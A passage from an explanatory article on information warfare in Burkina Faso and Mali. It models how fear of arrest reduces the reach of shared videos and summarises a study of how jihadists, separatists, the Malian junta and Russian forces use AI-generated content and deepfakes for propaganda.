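Fear can shrink an audience more than it reduces sharing. Suppose that 1,000 people see a video at first, and that sharing by every ten viewers brings in eight more. The audience is then

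1,000 + 800 + 640 + … = 1,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,000.

If fear of prison halves the sharing, every ten viewers bring in only four more, and the audience falls by two thirds, to 1,000 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1,670. The numbers are invented, but the effect helps the junta as long as people in Burkina Faso fear its police. People in Abidjan or Paris can share what they like, so the contest abroad is more equal.

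False accusations against a junta can also help it if it needs the public only to acquiesce. Philip Brant, who researches jihadism in West Africa, told RFI that constant false reports of massacres make true reports less credible.

Mali, also under military rule, has more sides in its information war than Burkina Faso. *Algorithms at War*, a September 2026 study from the Timbuktu Institute in Dakar, compares how those sides use AI. Sud Quotidien's *In Mali, generative AI joins the information war* summarises the study.

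| Side | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| JNIM, jihadists linked to al-Qaeda | Posters, some of them advertising real footage of attacks |
| Supporters of the FLA, Tuareg separatists allied with JNIM | Invented characters, including a fighter called Azzghim; one account that reposts him has 207,000 followers |
| Mali's junta and its supporters | Videos of army successes; one account has more than 436,000 followers |
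| Africa Corps, Russian forces fighting for the junta | Fake videos, fake news sites and AI-written comments, in the most sophisticated operation of the four |

On 25 April 2026, JNIM and the FLA, whose AI tools were cruder than their opponents', killed the defence minister and drove Malian and Russian forces out of the northern town of Kidal. allAfrica's *AI Deepfakes and Fake Fighters Reshape Mali's Information War* (2026) reports that deepfakes and coordinated campaigns afterwards presented Africa Corps favourably. A pro-army video about the recapture of Kidal had 4.7 million views. The study can't establish whether such videos improved Malians' opinion of the army, because it analysed what the sides published rather than public opinion. It concludes that AI amplifies existing divisions rather than creating new ones, according to AFP's *Generative AI a new tool in Mali's information war*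 (2026).

In both countries, the juntas also control national broadcasting, so their opponents have to find an audience elsewhere. The opponents behind the altered newscast had no station of their own, so they copied the government's, RTB, because viewers expect it to announce official decisions. If such forgeries become common, viewers may stop believing real broadcasts as well. That would matter most to Traoré during a coup attempt, when he would need officers to believe RTB's reports that he was still alive and in charge.
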